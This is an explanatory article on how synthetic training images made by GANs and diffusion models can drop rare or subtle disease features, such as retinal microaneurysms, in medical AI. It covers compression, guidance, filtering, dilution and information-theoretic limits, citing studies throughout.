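# Synthetic Training Data and the Loss of Rare or Subtle Disease Features in Medical AI

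## Synthetic data in medical AI and the features at risk

Synthetic medical data are images or patient records that a computer model generates, rather than data collected from patients. Developers of diagnostic software use them when real examples of a disease are scarce or when privacy rules make real examples hard to share. However, the model may leave out the signs that a diagnosis depends on.

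Suppose an eye clinic wants software to screen people with diabetes. It has 5,000 photographs of normal retinas and 50 that show microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the retina's capillaries that are the earliest sign of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. Because 50 is too few, the clinic trains an image-generating model on its photographs and uses it to produce 4,950 new pictures of retinas with microaneurysms. It then trains the screening software on the combined set, which is half healthy and half diseased.

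The invented clinic's problem is common. Nderitu, Nunez do Rio and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting a prognostic deep learning system for referable diabetic retinopathy and maculopathy*, worked with 72,559 eyes from a London screening programme, only 1,351 of which developed disease needing referral within two years. They generated up to four synthetic cases for every real one. Public datasets are also imbalanced. *Balanced Few-Shot Episodic Learning for Accurate Retinal Disease Diagnosis* (2025) describes one with more than 300 images of diabetic retinopathy and between 50 and 100 of a blocked branch vein.

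### How a classifier learns, and what imbalance does to it

Screening software of this kind is a classifier, a neural network that takes in an image and outputs a probability for each possible label, here "normal" or "microaneurysms". It is trained on photographs that specialists have labelled. The network makes a prediction, a formula called the loss measures how far the prediction is from the label, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce the loss. This process repeats many thousands of times. The network learns whatever pattern of pixels best separates the two groups of photographs, without being given a description of a microaneurysm.

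The loss is an average over all the images, so the larger class dominates it. In the clinic's original set, a network that always answers "normal" is right 99% of the time, and training does little to improve it. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) reports this collapse on small sets of trauma images, where the classifiers predicted only the most common class.

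Accuracy hides such a failure, so medical studies use other measures. Sensitivity is the fraction of diseased patients the classifier flags, so flagging 30 of 40 gives 75%. Specificity is the fraction of healthy patients it clears, so clearing 900 of 1,000 gives 90%. AUROC is the chance that the classifier scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one. If it does so in 85 of 100 pairs, the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The network that always answers "normal" has a specificity of 100%, a sensitivity of zero and an AUROC of 0.5.

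A simpler option than generating images is to weight errors on the rare class more heavily in the loss, or to show the network the rare images more often. But neither method adds new eyes to the training set. The network sees the same fifty retinas repeatedly and may memorise the layout of their blood vessels instead of learning to detect the dots.

### How the generators work

A generator here is a model that trains on real images and then produces new ones resembling them. Most medical work uses one of two designs.

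The older is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Networks*. It pairs two networks. The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers, z, into an image. The discriminator, D, takes an image, x, and puts out the probability that it is real. Training adjusts D to raise the following quantity and G to lower it:

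average of log D(x) over real images + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated ones

As a GAN trains, its discriminator, D, gets better at telling real images from generated ones, and its generator, G, gets better at producing images that D scores as real. If both networks had unlimited capacity, G should end up reproducing the distribution of real images exactly. In practice, GANs often produce a narrower range of images than they were trained on, a failure called mode collapse.

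A diffusion model instead learns to predict the noise in a noisy image. *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026) explains that training begins by adding random noise to real images step by step until only noise is left. To make a new image, the developer starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time, until a retina or a chest X-ray emerges. *Exploring the potential of generative artificial intelligence in medical image synthesis* (Khosravi, Purkayastha and colleagues, 2025) reports that GANs are fast but can miss some of the variety in the data, while diffusion models capture more of it but run slowly. Nderitu and colleagues needed almost ten hours on one graphics card to produce 9,071 retinal images.

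Without steering, either kind of model generates a random mix of the kinds of images in its training set. The simplest way to control the output is to train a separate generator for each class. The other is to supply labels during training, so that the network learns to associate them with certain images. Nderitu and colleagues used six such labels, including age group, ethnicity and whether the eye already had mild retinopathy. Newer models accept ordinary text. In Stanford Medicine's *AI steps into the looking glass with synthetic data*, the radiologist Curtis Langlotz describes typing "Moderate bilateral pleural effusion and mild pulmonary edema" (fluid around both lungs, and some within them) into a model called RoentGen and getting a matching chest X-ray.

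When a label or prompt leaves out a detail, the generator fills it in from the patterns it has learned. For example, "mild retinopathy" does not specify how many microaneurysms an eye has or where they are.

Synthetic images can be judged on fidelity and coverage. Fidelity is how closely individual synthetic images resemble real ones. Unnaturally straight vessels, which graders noticed in the London images, lower a synthetic retina's fidelity. Coverage is how much of the variety in the real data the synthetic data reproduce. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to measure it in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*. A neural network first converts every image into a point in a space of features. Each real point is then surrounded by a sphere that reaches to, for example, its fifth-nearest real neighbour. Coverage is the share of these spheres that contain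 at least one synthetic point. If the spheres around 40 of the clinic's 50 diseased retinas contain a synthetic one, coverage is 80%.

Most papers report a third figure, the Fréchet Inception Distance or FID. It too works on features, but it summarises each set of images by its mean (μ) and its covariance (Σ, how the features vary together) and measures the distance between the two summaries:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

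A lower FID means two sets of images are more alike, and identical sets score zero. Nderitu and colleagues reached 9.3, while earlier diffusion models for retinal photographs scored between 48.5 and 86.8 on other datasets. FID combines fidelity and coverage in one number, so two generators with quite different faults can have similar scores.

### Augmentation and replacement

Articles on this subject use "synthetic data" and "augmentation" loosely, and three practices get mixed up as a result.

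Classical augmentation makes altered copies of real images by flipping, rotating, cropping or recolouring them. It uses no generative model, and every copy traces back to a patient. It is still the most common method where patients are few. In the 118 rare-disease studies that Finetti, Roncaglia and colleagues (2025) reviewed in *Data Augmentation and Synthetic Data Generation in Rare Disease Research*, it made up 49.3% of the methods, compared with 26.1% for deep generative models.

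The clinic used generative augmentation, which adds a generator's output to a real training set. Its 50 real images of diseased retinas remain in the set, so a sign that the generator dropped is still present in training. But those 50 images now make up 1% of the diseased class.

Replacement means training on synthetic examples in place of real ones. A hospital that cannot release its patients' photographs might send a partner generated ones instead, and anything the generator left out would then be missing entirely from the partner's training data. Even Khosravi and colleagues, in a careful overview, treat "supplementing or replacing real data" as a single use, but a good result for one is fairly weak evidence about the other.

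### Rare features and subtle features

"Rare" and "subtle" should also be kept distinct, though they tend to be grouped together. A feature is rare when few patients in the dataset have it, and subtle when it is small, faint or easy to confuse with normal anatomy, however many patients have it.

Microaneurysms are subtle but common among people with diabetes. About one eye in seven in the London development set had mild retinopathy. According to *Microaneurysm segmentation in early diabetic retinopathy*, the lesions typically measure less than 125 micrometres across and barely stand out from the background. In *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging*, Lepetit-Aimon, Playout and colleagues (2026) had three senior retina specialists mark lesions on the same 51 photographs, and all three agreed on only 10% of the microaneurysms. Several of the marks turned out to be dust on the camera lens,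 which appeared at the same spot in different patients' pictures.

Metal plates and screws in limb X-rays are an example of the opposite case, a feature that is less common but obvious. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, trained a classifier to separate normal limb X-rays from abnormal ones. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on images with hardware, which made up 11% of the abnormal images, but only 0.76 on images with degenerative joint disease, which made up 43%. Some of that gap comes from bad labels, since the original labels identified only 60% of the degenerative cases, but the more common feature was clearly harder for the classifier.

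Disease features that are both rare and subtle are the most at risk. In another of their test sets, a radiologist classed 38 of 643 hip fractures as subtle. The classifier's sensitivity was 98.1% for all fractures and 90.0% for those 38. Rarity alone seems to have mattered less, since sensitivity was 95.7% for fractures just below the hip's bony prominences, which were even rarer at 29 cases.

A single label can cover very different forms of a disease. "Pneumonia" on a chest X-ray can mean a dense white lobe that a medical student would spot or a faint haze across both lungs that radiologists might argue over. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification. In their test images, 80% of the patients labeled with pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, already had a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition. The classifier's AUROC was 0.94 for them and 0.77 for the patients without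 a drain, who are the ones in danger. The overall AUROC was 0.87, which obscured this difference. A generator trained only on the label "pneumothorax" has no instruction to keep the drain-free cases at their true subtype share, meaning the fraction of the class's examples that show that form of the disease.

### The first result, and the claim against it

Medical imaging took up generated training data early, and most later papers cite a study of liver lesions. *GAN-based Synthetic Medical Image Augmentation for increased CNN Performance* (Frid-Adar, Diamant et al., 2018) used CT images of 182 lesions: 53 cysts, 64 metastases and 65 haemangiomas, which are benign tangles of blood vessels that can look like cancer. A classifier trained on the unaltered images got 57% right. Classical augmentation, which adds altered copies of the real images, raised that to 78.6%, but the gains stopped beyond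 about 5,000 images per training run. The team then trained one GAN per lesion type and added 3,000 generated lesions, which raised average sensitivity across the three types from 78.6% to 85.7% and specificity from 88.4% to 92.4%.

The classifier got 156 lesions right instead of 143. Eight of the extra 13 were metastases, the lesions a doctor least wants to miss. Still, these numbers are small, and 85.7% was the best result among the several amounts of synthetic data tested. Two radiologists, shown real and generated lesions in random order, told them apart only 62.5% and 58.6% of the time.

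*When Generative Augmentation Hurts* (2026) credits medical imaging, and this study in particular, with the idea of generating examples for under-represented classes. But the study's three lesion types were nearly equal in number, so it tested whether generated images help when every class is scarce. It did not check whether unusual-looking metastases still appeared in the GAN's output.

Hopes for synthetic data have since grown well beyond that result. *Synthetic data in medical imaging within the EHDS*, a paper on the European Health Data Space (the EU's framework for sharing health data), expects GANs to supply datasets that include rare edge cases. But in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) report that rare but critical findings vanish from what medical generators produce, and that false diagnostic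 confidence masks the loss. They trained each generation of models only on the output of the one before, which is harsher than the clinic's plan, so their result applies more directly to repeatedly replacing real data than to adding synthetic images to real photographs once.

The claim has two parts, and either could be true alone. The first is that synthetic data omit or underrepresent rare and subtle features, so a classifier trained on them gets worse at finding those features in patients. The second is that the usual checks fail to reveal this loss. The second part makes the first dangerous, because a clinic that could see that its generated retinal images had no microaneurysms would discard them and lose only some computing time.

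The London retinas are a small example of both. Their FID was good, but when the team set the label to mild retinopathy, graders tended to see no retinopathy. The team suspected that the model had trouble producing lesions as small as microaneurysms. This evidence is thin, since it comes from two graders and 50 generated images. It is also in some tension with another result from the same study, in which adding generated cases improved the classifier's AUROC on London patients, though not on patients from Birmingham.

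## Theory: how a generator loses rare and subtle features

The London retinas that were labelled "mild retinopathy" but showed no lesions could have lost them at several steps. Developers usually compress the real images, train the generator on the compressed images, sample from it with settings that favour clean-looking images, and sometimes filter the results. Each step can remove signs of disease, but rare and subtle signs are not affected equally at every step. Calculations below without a cited source use invented numbers to illustrate the mechanism.

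### Errors averaged over every pixel

A diffusion model's loss is the squared error of its noise predictions, averaged over every pixel of every image:

loss = average of (true noise − predicted noise)²

A round lesion 10 pixels wide covers about 79 of the 262,144 pixels in a 512 by 512 photograph, or 0.03%. If the network's squared error on the lesion is ten times its error elsewhere, the loss for that image rises by less than 0.3%. If each of the eye clinic's 50 diseased retinas has one such lesion, lesions make up about three in every million pixels across the full set of 5,050 photographs. The effects of small size and rarity multiply, so this cause harms both kinds of feature, and it does the most damage to signs that are both small and rare.

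Averaging the loss over pixels would do no harm if training reached the lowest possible loss, where the prediction is right everywhere, including in lesions. But networks have limited capacity and developers stop training long before that point, so the errors most likely to remain are those that barely affect the loss. A GAN has no such per-pixel loss, but its discriminator scores whole images, and one missing dot is weak evidence that a retinal image is fake.

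Several teams have encountered this problem. In *NV-Generate-Body*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a diffusion model that generates three-dimensional maps of the organs and tumours in a CT scan. They write that the plain loss "systematically under-weights" small or rare structures, and they multiplied the error on lung tumours by up to 150 so that the surrounding lung would not outweigh it. *Lesion-Aware Adaptive Fourier Neural Operator for CT-to-PSMA PET Synthesis in Prostate Cancer* (2026) describes the same imbalance in a model that predicts a prostate-cancer PET scan from a CT scan, where large lesions as well as healthy tissue outweighed the small lesions.

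### Compression

Many current image generators are latent diffusion models, which rely on an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses each image into a small grid of numbers, and its decoder rebuilds an image from such a grid. The diffusion model trains only on the grids, so any detail the encoder discards never reaches the diffusion model.

A common setting shrinks each side of the image eightfold. The 512 by 512 photograph becomes a 64 by 64 grid, and each cell covers an 8 by 8 block of pixels. The 10-pixel lesion is then 1.25 cells wide. Each cell typically holds four numbers, which must encode the vessel edges and background texture in that block as well as any lesion. The lesion would be 2.5 cells wide with fourfold compression and about 0.6 with sixteenfold.

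Varma, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *MedVAE*, measured how much diagnostic information survives compression by training classifiers on the compressed grids instead of the images. On full-resolution wrist X-rays, the AUROC for fractures was 0.737. An eightfold autoencoder built for ordinary photographs cut it to 0.588, and the team's own, trained on more than a million medical images, cut it to 0.667. Shrinking the X-rays by blending neighbouring pixels gave 0.679, so the photographic autoencoder lost more than the smaller size required. Decoded images might look better than these figures suggest, because the classifiers read the grids directly. *Dense Temporal Contrast Synthesis via Conditioned Latent Transport* (2026) reports that eightfold compression discarded the finest blood vessels in contrast-enhanced scans, and its team trained a fourfold autoencoder instead.

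Bertrand and Cardei (2026) report contrary evidence in *A Diagnostic Gap Framework for Evaluating Reconstruction Fidelity in Weakly Supervised Mammography*. They passed images of breast lesions through two autoencoders and gave the rebuilt images to a fixed classifier. The classifier's AUROC for telling malignant lesions from benign ones changed by at most 0.005. However, they cropped the images around each lesion, so the lesion filled much more of the frame than it would in a whole mammogram. Their autoencoders also had shortcut connections that carry fine detail from the original image around the compressed grid. A generator making a new image has no original to take that detail from.

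The same experiment shows that the diffusion process can do damage on its own. When Bertrand and Cardei partly obscured each lesion with noise and had a diffusion model restore it, the AUROC for malignancy fell by 0.253. The AUROC for telling a mass from a calcification, an easier task that needs less fine detail, fell by only 0.105.

Compression mainly harms subtle features, whether rare or common, because large, obvious signs fill many cells. It can also misleadingly improve a generator's scores. Seyfarth, Frisch and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of reconstruction fidelity and evaluation in medical image synthesis*, trained 27 generators of lung CT scans and 24 of chest X-rays, each with a different autoencoder. Stronger compression made the rebuilt images less accurate but improved the average FID, where lower is better. Of the 27 CT generators, the one whose autoencoder rebuilt scans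 most accurately ranked 22nd on FID, and the one with the best FID ranked 25th on reconstruction accuracy. A developer choosing by FID alone would tend to pick an autoencoder that erases more detail.

### Copies and blends

A diffusion network with the lowest possible loss on the clinic's photographs would generate only those photographs, since the training set contains nothing else. New images appear because the fit is imperfect. With many thousands of examples, an imperfect fit tends to produce plausible new combinations, but with 50 the generator may copy individual retinas or blend them.

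Medical image generators often copy their training data. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) summarises work by Dar and colleagues, who detected memorisation in about 37% of patient scans across CT, MRI and X-ray diffusion models, and by Akbar and colleagues, who found it more likely when the training set was small. Copying also seems to increase with compression. Seyfarth and colleagues used 10,000 training X-rays, of which between 499 and 714 had a close match among the generated images at sixteenfold compression, compared with between 224 and 364 at fourfold.

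If a generator copies a retina from its training data, the microaneurysms survive, but the copy gives the classifier no new information and may leak a patient's photograph. If it blends several retinas, the lesions nearly disappear, because microaneurysms sit in different places in different eyes. *SLIM-Diff* (2026), which generates brain scans of people with epilepsy, warns that a model without labels tends to learn a dataset average that may match no plausible anatomy.

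In *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging*, Dombrowski and Kainz (2026) tested what happens to rare features by planting an artificial mark, such as a small grey circle, in a few training images. They trained diffusion models on the altered set and looked for the mark in the output. The models either left it out or reproduced the whole training image that contained it. A model that had learned the mark as a feature would have drawn it in new patients' images.

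This is the most direct evidence that scarcity forces a generator to either copy or forget, and the effect falls mostly on rare features. The evidence is limited because the planted marks have no connection to the surrounding anatomy, whereas a real lesion usually shares colours, textures and typical locations with other lesions in the dataset. A rare disease may therefore be easier for a generator to learn than a rare grey circle.

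### Guidance and truncation

A diffusion model often follows its label only loosely. Most developers correct this with classifier-free guidance, which runs the network twice at each step, once with the label and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = prediction without label + ω × (prediction with label − prediction without label)

At ω = 1 this is the ordinary labelled prediction. Larger values give sharper images that match the label more obviously. The effect is roughly to sample each image x in proportion to p(x) × p(label | x)^ω, where p(label | x) is the probability that the label fits the image. As ω increases, images that clearly fit their label become more common and ambiguous ones become rarer.

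This makes subtle disease rarer in the output. Suppose 10% of diseased retinas have only faint signs, and the probability of the label "diseased" is 0.3 given an image of one of these and 0.9 given an image of any other diseased retina. With ω = 2, the share of faint cases in the output falls to about 3.6%, and with ω = 3 to 1.2%. By this formula, a rare form that nobody could mistake for health would remain in the output.

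*Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Jin, Shi and Gu, 2025) models a class as several clusters of images of different sizes and derives how guidance moves samples among them. Early on, when the image is almost pure noise, guidance pulls samples towards the weighted average of the clusters, which lies nearer the big ones, so few samples stay close enough to a small cluster to end up in it. In the last steps, guidance pulls the samples in each cluster closer together, which removes fine variation.

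Jin and colleagues' tests on everyday pictures were consistent with this. Strong early guidance produced bathrooms with similar windows and colours. In another test, they generated pictures of a futuristic city from the same noise, disturbed them slightly midway and finished them with either weak or strong guidance. The strongly guided pictures differed from one another a quarter as much as the weakly guided ones. They did not test medical images, but the mathematics concerns clusters of any kind. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) also states that guidance suppresses the less common forms among images made from one prompt.

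Truncation has a similar effect in GANs. Developers draw the random numbers z only from near the centre of their usual range, which yields more typical-looking images and fewer odd ones. Both settings therefore harm rare and subtle features. Guidance does, however, make a requested lesion more likely to appear. In the CT maps that Zhao and colleagues generated, stronger guidance raised the share containing a requested liver tumour from 35–45% to 60–80%, although the share was lower for the smallest tumours.

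### Coarse labels and prompts

Even a perfect generator given only the label "pneumothorax" would produce each form of collapsed lung about as often as it appeared in the training images. If those images resembled the test images that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined, four out of five generated cases would have a chest drain. A developer who generated 10,000 more cases would still get mostly treated patients.

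Real generators may produce rare features even less often than they appear in the training data. Dombrowski and Kainz compared ordinary prompts, which fit many training images, with surprising prompts, which fit very few. Ordinary prompts suppressed the planted marks even when they appeared repeatedly in the training data, while surprising prompts brought back the memorised image. So a developer who asks for the disease in general tends to lose the rare form, but describing the rare form precisely may reproduce a real patient's scan.

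This mechanism mostly harms rare forms within a class. If nearly every patient with a disease has a subtle sign, the examples generated under that disease's label would include it, provided the earlier steps had preserved it.

### Filters that keep recognisable images

Some developers check generated images with a classifier and discard those it doesn't recognise. Choudhary (2025), in *Aiding Medical Diagnosis through Image Synthesis and Classification*, built such a system for microscope images of nine kinds of colorectal tissue. The system checked each generated image with a classifier that was 99.76% accurate on real images, and generated replacements until the classifier's label matched the prompt. Choudhary also describes an earlier system, HistoGAN, which discards images that its classifier labels with low confidence.

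The filter removes images that plainly show the wrong thing, but it also removes correct images that are hard to recognise. Suppose it accepts 95% of retinal images with typical signs of disease and 40% of those with faint signs, and the faint cases make up 10% of the generator's output. After filtering, they make up 4.5%. The system replaces every rejected image, so the change does not show up in the total number of images.

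A filter trained on the same patients as the downstream classifier will share its weaknesses. If a developer used the pneumothorax classifier from the hidden-stratification study as a filter, it would probably reject more of the cases without a chest drain, which the training set most needs. Filtering therefore does the most harm to subtle features, and to rare features when the classifier has seen too few examples to recognise them. Choudhary did not measure how many atypical images the system discarded, and each of its nine tissue types had around 10,000 training examples, so this part of the argument is inferred from how such filters work.

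### The frequency mismatch

Any image can be broken down into patterns that repeat at different spatial frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad shapes, such as the outline of the heart, while high frequencies carry sharp edges and fine texture, including much of what makes a small lesion visible. Generated images often have the wrong amount of high-frequency content, partly because neural networks learn some frequency bands more easily than others.

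*Rethinking Bias in Generative Data Augmentation for Medical AI* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, AAAI, 2026) examined whether this mismatch explains why synthetic images sometimes make classifiers worse. It used three tasks, each with a different generator: brain tumours on MRI, an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, and diabetic retinopathy on retinal photographs. In all three, the average frequency profiles of real and synthetic images clearly differed. A classifier trained only on real images also separated the two sets in its feature space.

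They then corrected the synthetic images in two steps. The first adjusted the high frequencies of each synthetic image to match those of the 200 real images most similar to it. This left the image distorted, so a second network, trained only on real images, repaired it. The team trained three types of classifier for each task, nine combinations in all, and averaged five runs of each.

Uncorrected synthetic images raised the AUROC in five of the nine combinations, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in two. Corrected images gave a higher AUROC in all nine combinations than either real images alone or uncorrected synthetic ones. According to the paper's text, all three brain-tumour classifiers lost accuracy with uncorrected images, but its results show that only two did. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 78.3% to 72.3% with uncorrected images and rose to 84.3% with corrected ones.

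Two things weaken the conclusion that the mismatch caused the harm. First, Liu and colleagues recommend correcting every image, including real and test images, but they report no classifier trained on corrected real images alone, so some of the gain may come from the image processing itself. Second, the AUROC gains over real data were largest for enlarged heart, at about 0.055, and smaller for retinopathy, at 0.018 to 0.039, although retinopathy depends far more on fine detail. The team suggests the retinopathy gains were smaller because colour photographs are harder to correct. The study is fairly good evidence that a mismatch makes synthetic data less useful, but weak evidence that the mismatch erases small lesions, because the team did not look at lesions separately.

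The mismatch could also cause missed diagnoses for reasons largely unrelated to lesion size. In the eye clinic's plan, 4,950 of the 5,000 diseased images are synthetic and none of the healthy ones are. A classifier can cut its training loss by detecting the generator's texture and ignoring the retina. Real patients' photographs lack that texture, so the classifier would label diseased patients as healthy. The risk is greatest for rare diseases because developers fill those classes with synthetic images.

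### Dilution

Even a small loss of rare features in the generator can change what the downstream classifier learns, because synthetic images usually outnumber real ones. Suppose a hospital has 100 real images of a disease, 10 of which show a subtle form, and its generator produces that form in 2% of its output. If the hospital adds 900 synthetic images, 18 of them will show the subtle form. The number of subtle images rises from 10 to 28, but their share of the disease class, now 1,000 images, falls from 10% to 2.8%.

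In general, the subtype share after augmentation is

(real images × real share + synthetic images × generator's share) ÷ all images

and it drifts towards the generator's share as the hospital adds more. Replacement goes there at once, giving 2% with no real subtle images left.

The subtle form's share of the images matters because the training loss is an average over images. A classifier that learned only the obvious form would misclassify 10% of the diseased images before augmentation but only 2.8% afterwards, so training would do much less to correct the error. If the hospital had instead shown the classifier each real image ten times, the class would also have 1,000 images, but 100 of them would show the subtle form.

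The number of subtle-form images also matters. With 1,000 healthy images in the training set, the subtle form goes from 0.9% of all images to 1.4%, so its overall weight in the loss rises. Whether a classifier gets better or worse at finding it depends on whether the 18 new images add anything that the 10 real ones lack. Dilution could therefore lower sensitivity for a subtle form as the dataset grows, but it won't necessarily do so.

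### Disease labels on images without lesions

The arithmetic so far assumes that every synthetic image labelled as diseased shows some disease. When an image shows none, the classifier trains on a healthy-looking image with the wrong label.

Suppose 90 of the hospital's 900 synthetic images have no lesion, about three times the 28 images that show the subtle form. Among the images that look normal, 1,000 are healthy and 90 carry the disease label, so the classifier minimizes its loss by giving a normal-looking image an 8% chance of disease. Scores for healthy patients rise. To avoid many false alarms, the hospital must raise the score at which the software flags a patient, and the software then misses faint cases, which scored only slightly higher than normal. The classifier may also learn to distinguish the 90 from healthy images by something else, such as the generator's texture.

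When Zhao and colleagues asked a generator for CT maps with a small liver tumour, only 42% of the maps contained one of at least one millilitre, though some of the others may have had a tumour just under that size. Rarity can't explain the result, because liver tumours were the most common type in their library, with 615 examples against 63 for lung tumours, and small lung tumours appeared 82% of the time. Zhao and colleagues attributed the low liver figure to the liver's much larger area, which dominates the training signal. They had also given liver tumours a weight of only 2 in the loss, against 150 for lung tumours.

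This failure is at least easy to find when the generator produces maps, because the map records whether the tumour is there. A developer can label the example from the map instead of from the request. With an ordinary generated photograph, someone has to check the image for the tumour.

### What engineering can remove

Several of these causes are settings that a developer can change. Using fourfold compression or an autoencoder trained on medical images takes more computing time but preserves more detail. Developers can also weaken guidance in the early and late steps and keep it strong in the middle, as Jin and colleagues did. At their strongest setting, this cut the FID from 39.0 to 30.3 and raised their measure of diversity from 1.08 to 1.22. Generating unusual images on purpose is harder. *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models* (2026) found that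 steering a generator towards images a classifier scores as unlikely members of a class does produce rare forms, but with much worse image quality unless a second guidance term maintains it.

Lesion masks, which map where the disease lies, address the problem of averaging the loss over all pixels. Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Lesion-DDPM*, trained a generator on 80 brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis. They fed it the masks at several depths of the network and weighted the loss towards lesion voxels (the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels). Its squared error inside lesions was 0.048, compared with 0.105 for a diffusion model that had the same masks but an unweighted loss. *LesionDiffusion* (2025) goes further by running the diffusion only within the lesion's mask, and it uses text to control the lesion's attributes.

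Putting too much weight on a lesion during training can distort the generated image. In *Lesion-Aware Post-Training of Latent Diffusion Models for Synthesizing Diffusion MRI* (2025), extra training with a lesion term cut the error inside stroke lesions by 12.4%, but raising the weight further distorted the whole image. Zhao and colleagues found that heavy weights on the tumour alone made it too large, and they had to extend the weighting to a ring of tissue around it.

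Someone also has to draw the masks, which is feasible for a liver tumour but much less so for microaneurysms, on which even retina specialists seldom agree.

Class-specific training helps a generator preserve broad, labelled classes. A developer can train a separate generator on each form of a disease or show the rarer cases more often, as *SLIM-Diff* did by presenting patients with and without lesions equally often. But both methods work only for forms that somebody has already identified and labelled, so they can't target a subtype hidden inside a broad label.

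No training setting can make up for patients missing from the dataset. Weighting can make three cases of a rare fracture count for more in training, but it adds no information about how a fourth would differ. Raja and Reddy (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence, explainable deep learning, and generative models for osteoporosis* that generators are meant to solve data scarcity but need large, varied datasets to work, which limits synthetic data for men, children and people with atypical fractures. Dombrowski and Kainz observe that protecting privacy adds to the difficulty, because training a model not to memorise individuals also makes it less likely to reproduce their unusual features.

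The most promising way around this is to use outside information. Raja and Reddy suggest pretraining on large medical image collections before fine-tuning on the small one. *One-shot synthesis of rare gastrointestinal lesions improves diagnostic accuracy and clinical training* (2025) starts from a single endoscopy image of a rare lesion and adds a collection of common-disease images. The common-disease images can add variety to the surroundings and perhaps to the lesion's general texture, but the features specific to the rare lesion still come from one patient.

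## Theory: what extra generated samples can and cannot add

Even a generator free of every fault described so far would learn about microaneurysms only from the clinic's 50 diseased retinas. The 4,950 photographs it produces come from no new patients. Information theory sets an exact limit on what they can add, and statistics explains why a classifier may still improve.

### The data processing inequality

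Let X be the facts the clinic wants its software to learn, such as the forms diabetic retinopathy takes and how common each is. Let D be the real dataset and S the synthetic images. Mutual information, written I(X; D), measures how much knowing D reduces uncertainty about X. It is zero if X and D are independent.

The data processing inequality is the rule that processing data cannot increase the information they hold about their source. A generator trained only on D turns D and some random numbers into S, and the random numbers have nothing to do with retinas. Therefore

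I(X; S) ≤ I(X; D)

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, write about language models, but their short proof applies to any generator. It starts from two ways of adding up the information in D and S together:

I(X; D, S) = I(X; D) + I(X; S | D) = I(X; S) + I(X; D | S)

The vertical bar means "given", so I(X; S | D) is what S adds for someone who already has D. Here it is zero, because the only thing in S that does not come from D is the random numbers. The two sums then give

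I(X; S) = I(X; D) − I(X; D | S)

Mutual information is never negative, so S can contain at most as much information as D. The subtracted term is the information in the real photographs that is missing from the synthetic ones.

With augmentation, the eye clinic keeps its real photographs, so it has both D and S, and its total information about X is still I(X; D). With replacement, a partner hospital receives only the synthetic photographs and has I(X; S), which may be much less. Both results hold however many images the generator makes.

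*Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi, 2026) proves the same for Fisher information, which measures how precisely a dataset lets us estimate a number, such as the share of diseased eyes with a certain sign. Adding any amount of synthetic data to a real sample does not change its Fisher information. The paper compares this to the bootstrap, a standard method of drawing repeatedly from one sample, in which even a million draws add no information about the population.

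Suppose 10 of the clinic's 50 diseased retinas show bleeding. The best estimate of the true share is 20%, with a 95% range of roughly 9% to 31%. If the generator reproduces that share perfectly, about 1,000 of the 5,000 diseased images will show bleeding. Anyone who treated those images as 5,000 real patients would calculate a range of 19% to 21%, even though the images add no information about the true share. Dale and colleagues conclude that recipients of synthetic data need to know how many real subjects were used to build the generator.

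### Why generated samples can still help

The inequality limits the information in a dataset, but a neural network extracts only part of it. A network that memorises the blood vessels of 50 retinas would have memorised different details from another 50. Variance is the error caused by this dependence on the particular sample, and bias is the error that would remain on average over many such samples. A generator can reduce variance because it smooths the data, but this usually adds some bias.

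Suppose the clinic measures the width of one microaneurysm in each of its 50 diseased eyes. A chart of the 50 widths is jagged, with gaps at widths that none of the eyes had. A smooth bell curve fitted to the measurements fills the gaps and is probably closer to the truth for ordinary widths. But if one eye had an unusually large lesion, the bell curve gives that width almost no probability. Smoothing therefore helps most where there are enough examples to show a pattern, and it can erase unusual cases.

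Huang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models*, split the error of an estimate made from synthetic data into three parts:

expected squared error = sampling error + training error + bias²

Sampling error comes from drawing a limited number of synthetic examples, and it shrinks towards zero as the developer draws more. Training error comes from the generator's dependence on the particular data and random settings used to train it. Bias is the generator's systematic error. Drawing more samples reduces neither training error nor bias, so the total error falls only to a minimum level. If the generator just copied the real examples, that minimum would be the error of the real data alone, and only smoothing can lower it.

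Their experiment, in computational chemistry, fit this pattern. They trained a diffusion model on 0.1 nanoseconds of a simulated molecule's motion and used its output to estimate how one of the molecule's energies fluctuates. The error fell until they had about 4 nanoseconds of synthetic data, when the estimates were as accurate as those from 0.25 to 0.50 nanoseconds of real simulation. The synthetic data helped, but 40 times as much of it was only as useful as 2.5 to 5 times as much real data. These estimates were averages over whole trajectories, which smoothing suits. Huang and colleagues caution that estimating rare events would need a model that is accurate about rare events.

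*Beyond Real Data* (Shidani, Farghly et al., 2025) treats synthetic data as a regulariser, which keeps a model from fitting its few real examples too closely. For a simple regression model, it derives an error bound with one part that shrinks as the proportion of synthetic data rises and another that grows. The sum is U-shaped, so the bound is lowest at some mixture of real and synthetic data. The better the generator, the more synthetic data the best mixture contains.

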